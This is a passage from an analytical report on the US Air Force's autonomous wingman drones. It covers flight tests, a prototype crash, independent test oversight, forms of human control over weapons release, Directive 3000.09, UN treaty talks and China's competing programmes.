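Those changes are a sign of fast learning, but they mean the flights were not 21 trials of one program. The pilots also switched between AI programs in the air, and the Air Force Research Laboratory said engineers could replace the onboard software in minutes. Even if every flight had used the same version and no pilot had needed to step in, 21 clean flights would rule out only failure rates above about 13%. Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme for DARPA, said only that the purpose was to demonstrate "we can safely test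 these AI agents", which is a more modest claim than saying they are safe to deploy.

The dogfights also left out the hardest part of a CCA's task, because they tested manoeuvring more than recognition. The X-62A and its opponent exchanged data throughout, so the AI received the opponent's position and did not have to find it with radar. The opponent was the only other aircraft in the fight, so the AI did not have to tell friend from enemy or protect a friendly fighter.

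Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the X-62A in May 2024 as it flew within 1,000 feet of a crewed F-16. After about an hour in the air, he said he would trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons (Copp, 2024, *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard flew against*). He added that people would always oversee the use of weapons. One flight cannot justify that trust, particularly with a safety pilot in the back seat. FlightGlobal reported that the X-62A always flies with a safety pilot, whereas a CCA has no pilot aboard.

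The programme makes a good case for flying early. Its engineers fed data from real flights back into the simulator and retrained the software. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told Copp that "it's all guesswork" until an aircraft actually flies, and that waiting longer to find out what works delays useful systems. His argument supports early test flights with a pilot ready to take over, but not early delivery to squadrons.

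### The crash of a YFQ-42A

On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off at General Atomics' airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics and the Air Force reviewed the accident together, and the company's *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributed it to "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft".

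The centre of gravity is the point at which an aircraft balances. The drone has a "non-linear inversion autopilot", according to *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026). This type of autopilot starts from the desired movement and works backwards, through equations that describe the aircraft, to find the control settings that will produce it. Those equations include the aircraft's weight and balance. If these values are wrong, the controls may move too far or not far enough, and just after take-off an aircraft has little height in which to recover. In its statement, the company does not explain how the miscalculation arose.

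Engineers changed the software, and technical authorities approved the changes. A company spokesperson told Defense One that flights had resumed on 20 May, 44 days after the crash (*General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap*, 2026). Ground tests had continued in the meantime.

David Alexander, the president of General Atomics' aircraft business, told Trimble that the company had flown close to 700,000 sorties with its standard autopilot. But the company had built that autopilot for drones that fly long distances without hard manoeuvres. The YFQ-42A needed a new one that could handle sharp turns without overstressing the aircraft, and the new autopilot had flown only about 43 times. Alexander said the company had found a problem with it and fixed it.

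Forty-three flights are far too few to reveal a rare fault. Forty flights without a crash would have ruled out only crash rates above about 7%. One crash in 43 flights rules out only rates above about 11%, and that figure combines flights from before and after the software repair. The repaired version is probably safer, but testers had to start a new flight record for it.

### Why the crash was not a failure of the AI pilot

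The autopilot is part of the drone's flight autonomy, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) distinguished from the mission autonomy that Shield AI and Collins were developing. The published cause of the crash is a mistake about how to fly the aircraft. There is no sign that the drone chose a dangerous path, mistook another aircraft for an enemy or pursued a faulty objective.

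The review concerned a different layer of the software from the mission autonomy. Critics of early deployment therefore should not cite the crash as a case of military AI turning on its own side, and supporters should not cite the repair as evidence that the mission autonomy works.

The crash does support a narrower argument for speed. The fault appeared in an uncrewed prototype over a desert, the crash injured nobody, and the Air Force was flying a corrected version just over six weeks later. Because the service was developing two types of drone, it could also keep working, and airmen from its experimental unit flew several sorties with the other type, the YFQ-44A, in the week of the crash. Col. Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter programmes, told Defense One that the response supported the service's decision to "accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk".

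Helfrich's principle is sound, but it also supports the critics, because taking risks in testing protects squadrons only if the tests continue until testers have found most of the serious faults. The Air Force ordered the YFQ-42A into production four weeks after its flights resumed. Alexander said of the pressure, "The customer says move quick, and we're moving quick." The order did not make the drone unsafe, since production aircraft can receive new software, but the Air Force committed money before the repaired autopilot could have built up much of a record.

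The crash also shows that a good record may be weak evidence of safety in new conditions. General Atomics' standard autopilot had more than nine million flight hours, but the company still made a serious mistake when it built one for a different kind of flying. Flight control is a long-established field with equations that engineers can inspect. Mission autonomy is newer, and its suppliers have much less experience of how it fails. The YFQ-44A flew with Shield AI's mission software on 24 February 2026, according to Aviation Week's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft Prototypes Progress On Autonomy Tests* (2026), less than four months before the production order.

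### How often independent testers find problems

Manufacturers and programme offices test whether an aircraft meets its design, while operational testers check whether ordinary crews can use it in realistic combat conditions. The services carry out most operational tests. DOT&E approves the test plans for major programmes and reports the results to Congress and the head of the Pentagon. Congress gave the office these duties in the 1980s to ensure that weapons would work in combat despite other pressures on a programme.

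The office's record shows why an independent check is useful. When it has enough data on a system, the office judges whether the system can carry out its missions ("effective"), whether it is reliable and usable enough in service ("suitable"), and whether it can survive attack.

| Systems that fully met the standard | Fiscal year 2025 | Previous nine years |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
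| Suitable | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

The 2025 figures cover too few systems to show a trend, but in the earlier figures, almost half of the systems that were far enough along to judge did not prove fully effective. Some of these partly met the standard, and programmes often correct such faults later. Still, an air force that relied on the makers' word would have fielded many weapons that did not yet work as promised.

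In 2025, DOT&E judged testing fully adequate for only 16 of 26 systems, partly adequate for six and inadequate for four. This was partly because some systems were fielded early without operational tests and some test versions differed from the ones in service. CCAs could have both problems if squadrons receive them early and companies keep changing their software.

The office also called for larger test ranges, more aircraft to play the enemy, and facilities where testers can safely operate many uncrewed systems together. Without these, testers may be unable to recreate a crowded battle with jamming, even if they have enough time.

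### Whether the testing offices have been weakened

According to Kane and Chaudhry, Hegseth gave DOT&E seven days to carry out the staff cuts of May 2025, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. Official documents support parts of their account.

DOT&E's annual report confirms "recent T&E workforce reductions" in the Pentagon and promises a study of the resulting gaps in expertise, but the passage gives no numbers for the cuts. The department made them before studying how they would affect testing, at a time when, by the office's account, it needed more people with software and data analysis skills to measure the risks of AI systems.

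The office had 173 systems on its oversight list on 30 September 2025. It had removed some programmes and merged others in a review that year, but its summary of the review does not give the numbers. The figure of nearly 100 dropped programmes is plausible but unconfirmed. If the office dropped that many by 30 September and added none, the list shrank by more than a third. Merged entries would make the reduction look larger than it was, because the office would still be overseeing those systems under another name.

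The annual report has no chapter on the CCAs, though the office may still oversee them. The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, does not assess them separately either. The public therefore has accounts of CCA testing from the Air Force and the manufacturers, but no independent judgement of it from either annual review.

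GAO examined other programmes that the Pentagon wanted to develop quickly. Of 40 that entered a rapid acquisition pathway between 2018 and 2025, 18 began with immature technology, which auditors found could delay the delivery of usable weapons. They recommended that such programmes start with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately, and the Pentagon agreed. The auditors were concerned with delay rather than friendly fire, but their finding weakens the assumption that skipping early steps gets a weapon into service sooner.

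### Evaluation bodies that exist mainly on paper

In the defence law for fiscal year 2026, Congress ordered the Pentagon to build more capacity for evaluating AI (Courtney, 2026, *The AI Acquisition Nexus*). The department had to set up a team by June 2026 to write common standards and test procedures for AI models. The law also called for a steering committee on AI's future and for "sandboxes", isolated computer systems where people can try out AI safely.

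Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had set up none of the three and missed every deadline. Courtney, a US Navy officer, confirms that the law required them, but he wrote in April, before the team was due. Kane and Chaudhry are therefore the only source for the claim that they do not exist, and the department may have acted since August.

These bodies would deal with AI across the department, so they might not test a CCA's mission software. Their absence would still matter, because they could set standards that the Air Force's own testers could use. Kane and Chaudhry cite Army evaluations from 2024 in which Project Maven's software identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. They want testers to repeat such comparisons for each new version. A similar test for CCAs could compare how often pilots mislabel friendly aircraft with and without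 the drones' help.

The Pentagon's test manual for AI-enabled systems already requires the government to use test data that the contractor did not use in training, according to Courtney, so that a system cannot pass simply because it was trained on the test data. But he found no joint standard for how many trials a military service must run, which statistical methods it may use or how much risk it may accept. The Air Force could approve a drone after 300 trials without a failure, while the Navy could require 3,000 before approving very similar software.

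## Whether people can keep control in a fight

The Air Force's main protection against friendly fire by CCAs is its rule that a human operator decides on every weapons release. The rule helps only if the operator has a working datalink, enough time to check the target, and attention to spare for the drone, and in a fight the operator can lack all three at once.

### Three forms of control

A person can control an armed drone by approving each attack, which military writers call being "in the loop", or by supervising the drone and stopping any attack that looks wrong, which they call being "on the loop". A person can also set limits before the drone takes off, such as restricting its attacks to a certain area, a period of time and particular enemy aircraft.

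| Form of control | Datalink | Time | Pilot's attention | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each attack | Must work before every shot | Enough to check the target | Required for every shot | The drone cannot fire |
| Supervising, with a power to stop | Must work until the drone fires | Enough to notice a mistake and send an order | Required throughout | The attack goes ahead, unless engineers have designed the drone to stop |
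| Setting limits beforehand | Not required in flight | Hours or days before take-off | Little or none in flight | The limits still apply |

Approval and supervision differ most when the operator does nothing. A distracted operator misses a chance to shoot if the drone needs approval, but lets the attack proceed if it needs only supervision. Engineers could make a supervised drone hold fire unless it keeps receiving a signal to continue, but then an enemy could again stop it from firing by jamming that signal.

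Limits set before a mission still work under jamming, but they cover only the situations planners foresaw. For example, a ban on firing into the return corridor does not protect a damaged fighter that has to leave the corridor.

An air force can combine the three forms. For example, it could require approval for every shot a CCA takes and also set areas where the CCA may not fire even with approval. This protects against both hurried operators and faulty software.

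### How much time the pilot has

Two aircraft closing at 600 metres a second cover 6 km in 10 seconds. If they start 60 km apart, the pilot has at most 100 seconds before they meet, which is long enough to question an identification. At 6 km, the pilot has time to press a button but hardly any to ask for a second check. The pilot's approval is therefore a stronger safeguard at long range than in a close fight.

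A pilot who supervises a drone can have even less time to intervene. Suppose the drone alerts the pilot five seconds before it fires. If the pilot takes three seconds to look at the display and two more to understand it, there is no time left to send the order to stop.

If the pilot is too busy to check the drone or send it orders for five minutes, the drone will travel 75 km in that time at 250 metres a second. A friendly aircraft flying towards it at the same speed will cover another 75 km, so the two could meet before the next order even if they were 150 km apart when the pilot last checked. Limits on where the drone may fly and fire therefore have to cover a very large area.

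Drones may also give pilots more time. In the Lieber Institute's *Clarity and Consequence* (2025), international lawyer Davit Khachatryan argues that a drone ahead of the fighter can draw enemy fire and detect threats earlier, so a pilot who would otherwise be dodging missiles can review the sensor data and call off a doubtful attack.

Khachatryan wrote about the legal duty to take precautions in attack, which includes verifying targets and cancelling an attack when doubts arise. The duty protects civilians, but a pilot must also be able to cancel an attack to protect a friendly fighter. He pointed out that this is possible only if the operator can reliably override the drone, and he wanted designers to guarantee how quickly an override takes effect under jamming. He also thought drones would raise the legal standard for pilots, because a pilot with more information and time has fewer excuses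 for a mistake.

### A test pilot overrides a turn

Major Greg Search, the first US Air Force pilot to operate a CCA, has published the most detailed account of supervising one, *A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026). He flew the YFQ-42A, and wrote that he changed "in a single keystroke" from a pilot into "something like a dog handler". From then on, software flew the aircraft, and his job was to take over if it went wrong.

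On the first live flight with the mission software, the drone had to hold a set height and speed inside an area on a map, and the software had to work out which way to turn to stay there. Search thought a person or an ordinary autopilot would have found this easy, but the drone made what he called an inappropriate turn. He commanded it to fly a heading the team had planned in advance, to reduce the chance that it would turn unexpectedly again and perhaps collide with another aircraft.

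The override worked, which is evidence that supervision can prevent an accident. But Search was watching one drone, had a safe heading ready, and had an expert on the software on call throughout the flight. A fighter pilot in combat may have none of these advantages. Search does not say how far the drone had turned or how quickly he reacted, so his account does not show how much time a pilot would need.

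The flight also shows that a task can be easy for a person but hard for software. An experienced pilot asked to patrol a slightly different area barely notices the change, but the software may never have trained on an area of that shape.

### Telling a clever surprise from a fault

Search's instinct as a test pilot was to stop whenever a machine surprised him. This is a sound rule for older software, because an aircraft that does something its engineers did not program has probably malfunctioned. He argues that it does not work for mission software that looks for its own solutions, because a surprising action may be better than the one the pilot expected.

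He gives the example of a drone patrolling an area when one corner becomes unavailable. A human pilot would follow the new boundary, but the drone might cut across the area to cover more ground. To the pilot of the crewed fighter, this could look like a navigation fault. Correcting it may make the patrol worse, but a pilot who gets used to letting such deviations pass may also fail to challenge a real fault.

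Search wants operators to "expect surprises and judge them on their merits". That may be good advice for a patrol with no other aircraft nearby. It is much riskier beside a crewed fighter, as a simple calculation shows. Let *p* be the chance that a surprising action is a fault, *B* the benefit if it is clever and *C* the harm if it is a fault. Letting the drone continue is worthwhile if (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pC*, which means that

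*p* < *B*/(*B* + *C*).

Suppose the benefit of letting a drone continue an unexpected action is 1 if the action isn't a fault. If the drone is alone and the harm from a fault would be 5, the pilot should let it continue when the chance of a fault is below about 17%. If the drone is close to a fighter and the harm would be 1,000, the chance has to be below about 0.1%. A pilot can hardly estimate such a small chance in a few seconds, so near a crewed aircraft the old habit of stopping the drone whenever it does something unexpected is still better.

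### The manual Search proposes

Search has reviewed the Air Force's draft operating manuals for CCAs and says no guidance yet teaches operators to judge whether a drone that behaves unexpectedly is "smart or broken". He proposes a single manual for supervising this kind of flight software on any type of aircraft. The Air Force already publishes manuals for missions that involve several types of aircraft, such as flight testing and evacuating patients.

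The manual would rate tasks, such as staying inside a boundary or timing a weapon's release, by how difficult they are for the software. It would express the risk as a probability, using simulations to map where the software is reliable. The rating would also account for the operator. A task that needs frequent orders would count as harder if the operator is in a fighter and can send an order only every five minutes.

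Search rejected three alternatives. He thought senior leaders should not dictate how units use the drones, because the people who fight with them should decide what is useful. He also thought that a vague instruction to expect the unexpected would give pilots nothing to act on, and that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons was too general to include the details.

The proposal is sensible, but its probabilities would be only as reliable as the tests behind them, and testers would need very many realistic trials to estimate how likely the rarest mistakes are. Search recognises part of this problem, warning that simulated sensor data may be better than the data in a real mission, and that software with ten thousand years of perfect training data could still fail because of a bug in its latest update. Operators would therefore have to know which version of the software each probability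 applied to.

He accepts these risks because he thinks improvisation is the reason to buy such drones. He writes that commanders who will not allow it should buy remotely controlled drones or missiles instead. This goes too far, because a drone that improvises its search pattern but follows fixed rules near friendly aircraft would still be more useful than a missile.

### When pilots trust the display too much

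Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can turn human approval into a formality. Hayhurst and colleagues wrote that excessive trust had made the Patriot a fully autonomous weapon in practice, although its crews still had to approve the shots.

People pay less attention to a system as it does more of the work and seems more reliable, so human control gets harder to keep as the technology improves. Suppose a drone wrongly labels 1 friendly aircraft in 100 as hostile, and an alert pilot misses 10% of those mistakes. The pilot will then approve an attack on 1 friendly aircraft in 1,000. If engineers make the drone ten times as accurate, but the pilot comes to trust it so much that 80% of its mistakes go unnoticed, the figure falls only to 0.8 in 1,000, instead of the 0.1 in 1,000 it would reach if the pilot stayed alert.

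These figures are invented, and neither Hayhurst and colleagues nor Khachatryan measured the effect in pilots who command CCAs. Most of the real evidence comes from accidents. Scharre, a researcher at CNAS, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that people had died in Teslas because they trusted the early autopilot too much. Those deaths show that the danger exists, but not how large it would be in a fighter, because military pilots have far more training than most drivers.

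The Air Force could measure how much a drone's labels influence pilots. Khachatryan recommends having the drone mislabel aircraft on purpose to test whether the operator notices. In a simulator, testers could show one group of pilots 300 friendly aircraft that the drone had labelled hostile, and show a comparable group the same aircraft and sensor data without the label. If the first group approved 60 attacks and the second 15, the label would have raised the error rate from 5% to 20%. The trials would also give pilots practice in catching mistakes that they might otherwise see only once in years of flying.

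Too little trust is also a problem. Hayhurst and colleagues note that people may stop using a system they distrust, and Search fears that operators under stress will reject anything they don't understand. Training therefore has to teach pilots when a drone is reliable, not just warn them to be careful. Hayhurst and colleagues say operators need to understand how the targeting system works, know the situation around it, and be able to question its choice of target. A pilot who sees only a red symbol on a screen cannot question that choice.

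### How many drones one pilot can manage

Search, a test pilot, says he can fly one drone at a time if he is landing it with a joystick, and potentially hundreds if he is managing patrols in fixed areas. These are his estimates, not experimental results. The number depends on how often each drone needs a decision, which explains why officials and companies can propose anything from three to eight drones per fighter without contradicting each other.

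Suppose each drone needs a decision every *T* seconds, each decision takes *d* seconds, and the operator can spend a share *a* of the time on drones. The operator can then manage at most

*aT*/*d*

drones. The table uses invented but plausible values.

| Situation | Each drone needs a decision every | Each decision takes | Share of time for drones | Most drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground operator, quiet patrol | 300 seconds | 10 seconds | 100% | 30 |
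| Fighter pilot, quiet patrol | 300 seconds | 10 seconds | 20% | 6 |
| Fighter pilot, close combat | 20 seconds | 10 seconds | 20% | 0.4 |

A pilot who comfortably manages six drones on patrol cannot properly supervise even one in close combat. An exercise that tests only patrols could make the Air Force too optimistic about how well pilots can supervise drones in a fight.

The formula also assumes that requests arrive at even intervals, but in combat they tend to arrive together. If eight drones request permission to fire at once, and the pilot spends 10 seconds on each request, the last drone waits 80 seconds for an answer. In that time, two aircraft closing at 600 metres a second get 48 km closer. The pilot will be tempted to approve all eight requests together, which is when automation bias does the most harm.

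Commanders can reduce fighter pilots' workload by giving control of the drones to an operator on the ground or in a larger aircraft behind the fighters. That operator has more time but relies on a longer radio link, which is easier to jam. The operator may also know less about what the fighter pilots are about to do. Hayhurst and colleagues mention the more speculative idea of connecting the drones to the pilot's nervous system so that the pilot does not need a screen. The pilot might then give orders faster but would still have to think about each target.

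### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, which Ash Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued in 2012. Scharre led the team that wrote it. The revised version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

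The directive does not specify what level is appropriate. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, noted that the phrase still lacked a clear definition. The flexibility is useful because a ship defending itself against a salvo of missiles needs faster decisions than a drone attacking a distant aircraft. But it also means a commander could call very little judgement appropriate. The directive does not require a person to approve every attack. Scharre told Rodriguez that senior officers often talk about keeping humans "in the loop", but that this is not official US policy.

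The directive's definitions roughly match the three forms of control:

- A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets itself, but an operator can step in and stop it.
- Any other autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets after activation without further action by an operator, within whatever limits its designers and commanders have set.

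A CCA that works as the Air Force describes would be semi-autonomous. The definition still allows the software to find and identify targets, rank them by priority and decide when to fire. The operator may also select a specific group of targets, such as "those four fighters", but not a general type, such as "any fighter of that model".

### Reviews, exemptions and waivers

Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. Before fielding, they must verify that the weapon has been tested for reliability under realistic conditions, that operators can understand its controls, and that engineers can reprogram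 it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions or targets change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, so the CCAs can avoid it as long as they have no mode in which they are meant to select targets themselves. The exemption would end if a software update added such a mode. The directive still requires realistic testing of semi-autonomous weapons, including tests of later changes.

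Another exemption covers supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed platforms against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. It applies only when the target is equipment, not people. The Air Force could perhaps use it for a CCA that automatically shot down missiles aimed at the fighter it accompanied, although the Air Force's rule on weapons release would still require an operator to make the decision.

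The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. A weapon that skipped the review would still need tests, because the waiver clause does not mention the directive's separate testing rules. But the reviewing officials would no longer have to check whether those tests were good enough.

Outsiders cannot tell how well the process works. A Pentagon statement quoted by Breaking Defense in 2023 suggested that no weapon had yet needed a senior review, but later official remarks were more ambiguous. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the department as sharing little about how it applies the directive.

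### How the directive treats unintended engagements

The directive defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. A drone that fired at a friendly fighter against its operator's wishes would clearly qualify. The case is less clear if the operator approved the shot because the display labelled the fighter hostile, since the operator did intend to hit that aircraft. It would probably still count, because commanders do not intend to attack their own side. A collision would probably not count, because the drone would not be using force.

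Designers must minimise the probability and consequences of such failures. The directive says this means reducing them to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, and that a weapon need not be so cautious that it never fires. This is reasonable, but the directive gives no figure for an acceptable level. It requires the under secretary for research to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Without a published threshold for CCAs, outsiders cannot check whether the Air Force has met one.

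The directive requires a weapon to break off an attack or request further instructions from its operator if it cannot finish within the time and area the operator intended. A drone whose link has failed cannot request instructions, so it would have to break off. This partly settles what a drone may do after an operator has approved a shot, but only if the operator or planners have set a time limit short enough to matter.

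### Attempts to change the directive in 2026

In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. He also ordered a review every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the 2023 text may not be the latest.

A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth that a hasty update could increase friendly fire. He asked how the new version would prevent autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and software that recommends targets, from causing attacks on American troops. He also suggested that an enemy might cause an accident with a badly protected weapon so that the host country would restrict American forces' use of its bases or airspace. He offered no evidence that an enemy had planned this, but it could weaken an air force that depends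 on foreign bases with little effort from the enemy.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill of June 2026 would put more of the policy into law, including the review process, according to Liang. It would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The Pentagon would also have to keep records of how weapons selected their targets and a database of failures and near misses. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon, and Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate text would pass Congress.

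The record of near misses could be the most useful part for CCAs. If a drone passes dangerously close to a fighter, or labels it hostile before the operator notices, engineers can learn of the problem before anyone dies. Near misses should also be much more common than fatal accidents, so testers would have more data.

The Pentagon revised its doctrine for choosing targets in April 2026, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. A new chapter describes future AI that starts actions while people monitor it, and says that the speed of war "may require" completely autonomous systems. It also warns of serious moral and legal problems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That response is about current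 practice, so it does not contradict the chapter, but together they show that the Air Force's rule for CCAs could change after the drones enter service.

### The case for a binding treaty

Supporters of a treaty think national policies such as the directive are too weak. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups called for a binding treaty to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The coalition Stop Killer Robots wants the ban to cover weapons that target people and those that humans cannot meaningfully control.

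The laws of war already require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. A person who activates a weapon that selects its own targets may not know what it will hit, when or where, and so may be unable to make those judgements. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has warned that such weapons make it hard to comply with the law because their effects are difficult to predict and limit, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

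The UN holds that states and people remain responsible for their use of autonomous weapons, because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine (Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026)). But a court may struggle to blame an operator for an attack the operator could not foresee. A treaty that required people to keep enough control to foresee a weapon's effects would make that responsibility easier to enforce.

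Competition is the strongest reason to make the rules binding on everyone. An air force that insists on human approval may worry that a rival without this rule will shoot first. A government under this pressure can waive its own policy in an emergency or rewrite it in 90 days. If all sides accepted the same limit, each could keep its pilots in control without expecting to lose as a result. Campaigners also want to act before armed forces buy large numbers of autonomous weapons and build their plans around them, because governments would then have much more to give up.

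Most of these arguments are about civilians, but they also apply to friendly fire. A weapon whose operator cannot predict what it will attack endangers every aircraft in the area. A treaty of this kind would probably allow CCAs as the Air Force describes them, because a person decides on each shot. It would mainly stop governments from dropping that requirement later.

### The result of the UN talks

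Countries have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines and bans blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026 its expert group agreed on elements for a possible agreement but did not decide whether the agreement should be binding. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed opening negotiations at the convention's review conference in Geneva in November.

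The conference ended early on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reported. Diplomats said that Russian objections to the rules of procedure had also forced some formal sessions to be cancelled. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so one country can block a proposal that all the others support.

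LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing The Guardian, reported that Ukraine was among the countries that supported a new protocol on autonomous weapons or were open to one. Its position is some evidence that countries at war can want such rules too.

Some observers and former military officials have suggested that supporters prepare to negotiate outside the convention. A separate treaty would not need Russian or American consent. It might put political pressure on countries that stayed out, including some of the main producers of these weapons, but it would not bind them. For at least the next two years, American policy rather than a new treaty will therefore determine how much control a pilot keeps in the CCA programme.

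### Enforcement, jamming and speed

Military opponents of a binding limit can object that nobody could enforce it. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, support arms control but explain why this objection is serious. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one, the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. AI has no equivalent physical sign that an inspector could measure.

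A drone that needs a pilot's approval can look the same as one that does not, because the difference may be a few lines of code. Even if a government let inspectors read the code, it could load another version after they left. Khachatryan proposes tamper-evident records of what the drone detected and what its operator ordered. These would help a country investigate its own accidents, but a rival would be unlikely to hand over its own records in a war.

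That compliance is hard to verify is a good reason not to rely on a treaty alone, but a weaker reason not to have one. Even without verification, a government willing to obey the rule would have to train its forces and design its weapons to comply. Fujimoto and Benz doubt that it is time for formal arms control and suggest that countries start by voluntarily telling each other more about their military AI.

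The second objection is that a rule requiring approval would favor whichever side is better at jamming, because a drone cut off from its operator could not fire. This is true, but a treaty could let a drone that loses its link finish an attack on targets a person had already selected, within a small area and for a short time. The drone would still be less useful under jamming, and its side would need other ways to fight, including crewed fighters and missiles.

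Speed may become the strongest argument against keeping people in control. Since at least the 1980s, warships have had automatic modes for shooting down missiles that arrive too fast for people to approve each shot. Scharre told Rodriguez that this kind of automated fighting could spread over several decades, until humans could only watch and change the general instructions. He quoted Bob Work, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, who asked what the United States would do if its competitors' machines made decisions that were "bad" but "faster".

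The objection that people decide too slowly is persuasive for defence against missiles, but less so for a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) attacking an aircraft tens of kilometres away. A pilot who has 100 seconds can check the target, and a machine that decides in one second may gain little by being faster. Speed matters more when many aircraft meet at short range, but that is also where misidentifying an aircraft is most likely to kill a friendly pilot.

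### Limits on escalation

Scharre thinks a total ban on autonomous weapons is unrealistic because armed forces have strong reasons to want them. He worries more about what he calls a "flash war", in which machines on both sides respond to each other so quickly that the fighting escalates before anyone can stop it. According to the summary published with his interview, he considers "circuit breakers" vital. The term comes from stock exchanges, which suspend trading when prices move too sharply.

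But Scharre also admitted to Rodriguez that war has no good equivalent to an exchange's power to halt all its traders at once, because nobody can call a timeout for both sides. A government can halt only its own drones, and the enemy may keep firing.

A practical version would therefore have to consist of limits that each side puts on its own weapons. One possible limit is a time after which a pilot's approval expires. A drone flying at 250 metres a second could travel no more than 30 km on a two-minute approval, compared with 75 km on a five-minute one. Another is a cap on the number of shots. If 12 drones carried two missiles each and shared a fault that made them attack friendly aircraft, limiting each drone to one shot per approval would leave half of the missiles unfired until a person had reviewed the situation.

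Both limits would work without a datalink or the enemy's agreement, so they avoid much of the enforcement problem. But an enemy who learned how long a permission lasted could stay out of reach until it ran out. Commanders would have to set the limits long enough for the drones to be useful, and share the exact values with their own pilots while otherwise keeping them secret.

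## What waiting costs and what hurrying has cost

Supporters of rapid deployment assume that a rival, usually China, will gain a decisive lead if the United States waits. For that to happen, China would have to field wingman drones first, the drones would have to work in combat, and a war would have to start before American drones caught up. Public evidence from 2025 and 2026 makes it plausible that China could field them first, but there is much less evidence that its drones work.

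### What China has displayed and what it has demonstrated

At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, China displayed at least four unnamed drones, including at least one loyal wingman, according to the South China Morning Post's *Beyond the parade, what China's new stealth drones mean* (2025). Chinese announcers called two tailless designs "unmanned air dominance planes". Janes, a defence intelligence company, judged that both were probably prototypes for operational testing.

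Two months later the Chinese air force released film of the GJ-11, a stealthy attack drone, flying with a J-20 stealth fighter. The Aviationist's *China Shows GJ-11 UCAV Flying with J-20 in First Public Clip* (2025) took this as a sign that the pilot of a single-seat J-20 can control such drones. But the film doesn't show who was steering the drone, and it could have been someone on the ground.

In November 2026, Chinese military media reported that a brigade in the south had added wingman drones to the ground simulators its younger pilots use. According to Indian Defense News' *AI-Powered Loyal Wingmen Join Chinese Fighter Pilot Training* (2026), the scenarios include waves of targets and electronic interference. China therefore seems to expect ordinary pilots, not just test pilots, to fly with drones, but the simulated drones in this training perform as well as their programmers assume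 real ones will.

China showed what looked like a full-size FH-97A, another of its wingman designs, at the Zhuhai air show in December 2026, along with pictures of the drone in flight tests. UA.News' *China shows apparently full-sized FH-97A drone in Zhuhai* (2026) cautioned that the air force markings on its side did not prove that it had entered service or finished testing. A state manufacturer also showed a light fighter with crewed and uncrewed versions, but only as models, according to Global Times' *China unveils light dual-mode fighter concept*.

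| What China showed | What it establishes | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| New drones at the 2025 parade | China is working on several designs | Whether all of them fly |
| The GJ-11 beside a J-20 | The drone can fly near a crewed fighter | Who controls it, and how it copes with hard turns |
| Wingman drones in simulators | Pilots are practising the tactics | Whether real drones behave the same way |
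| The FH-97A at Zhuhai | The design has reached flight tests | Whether it can fight |
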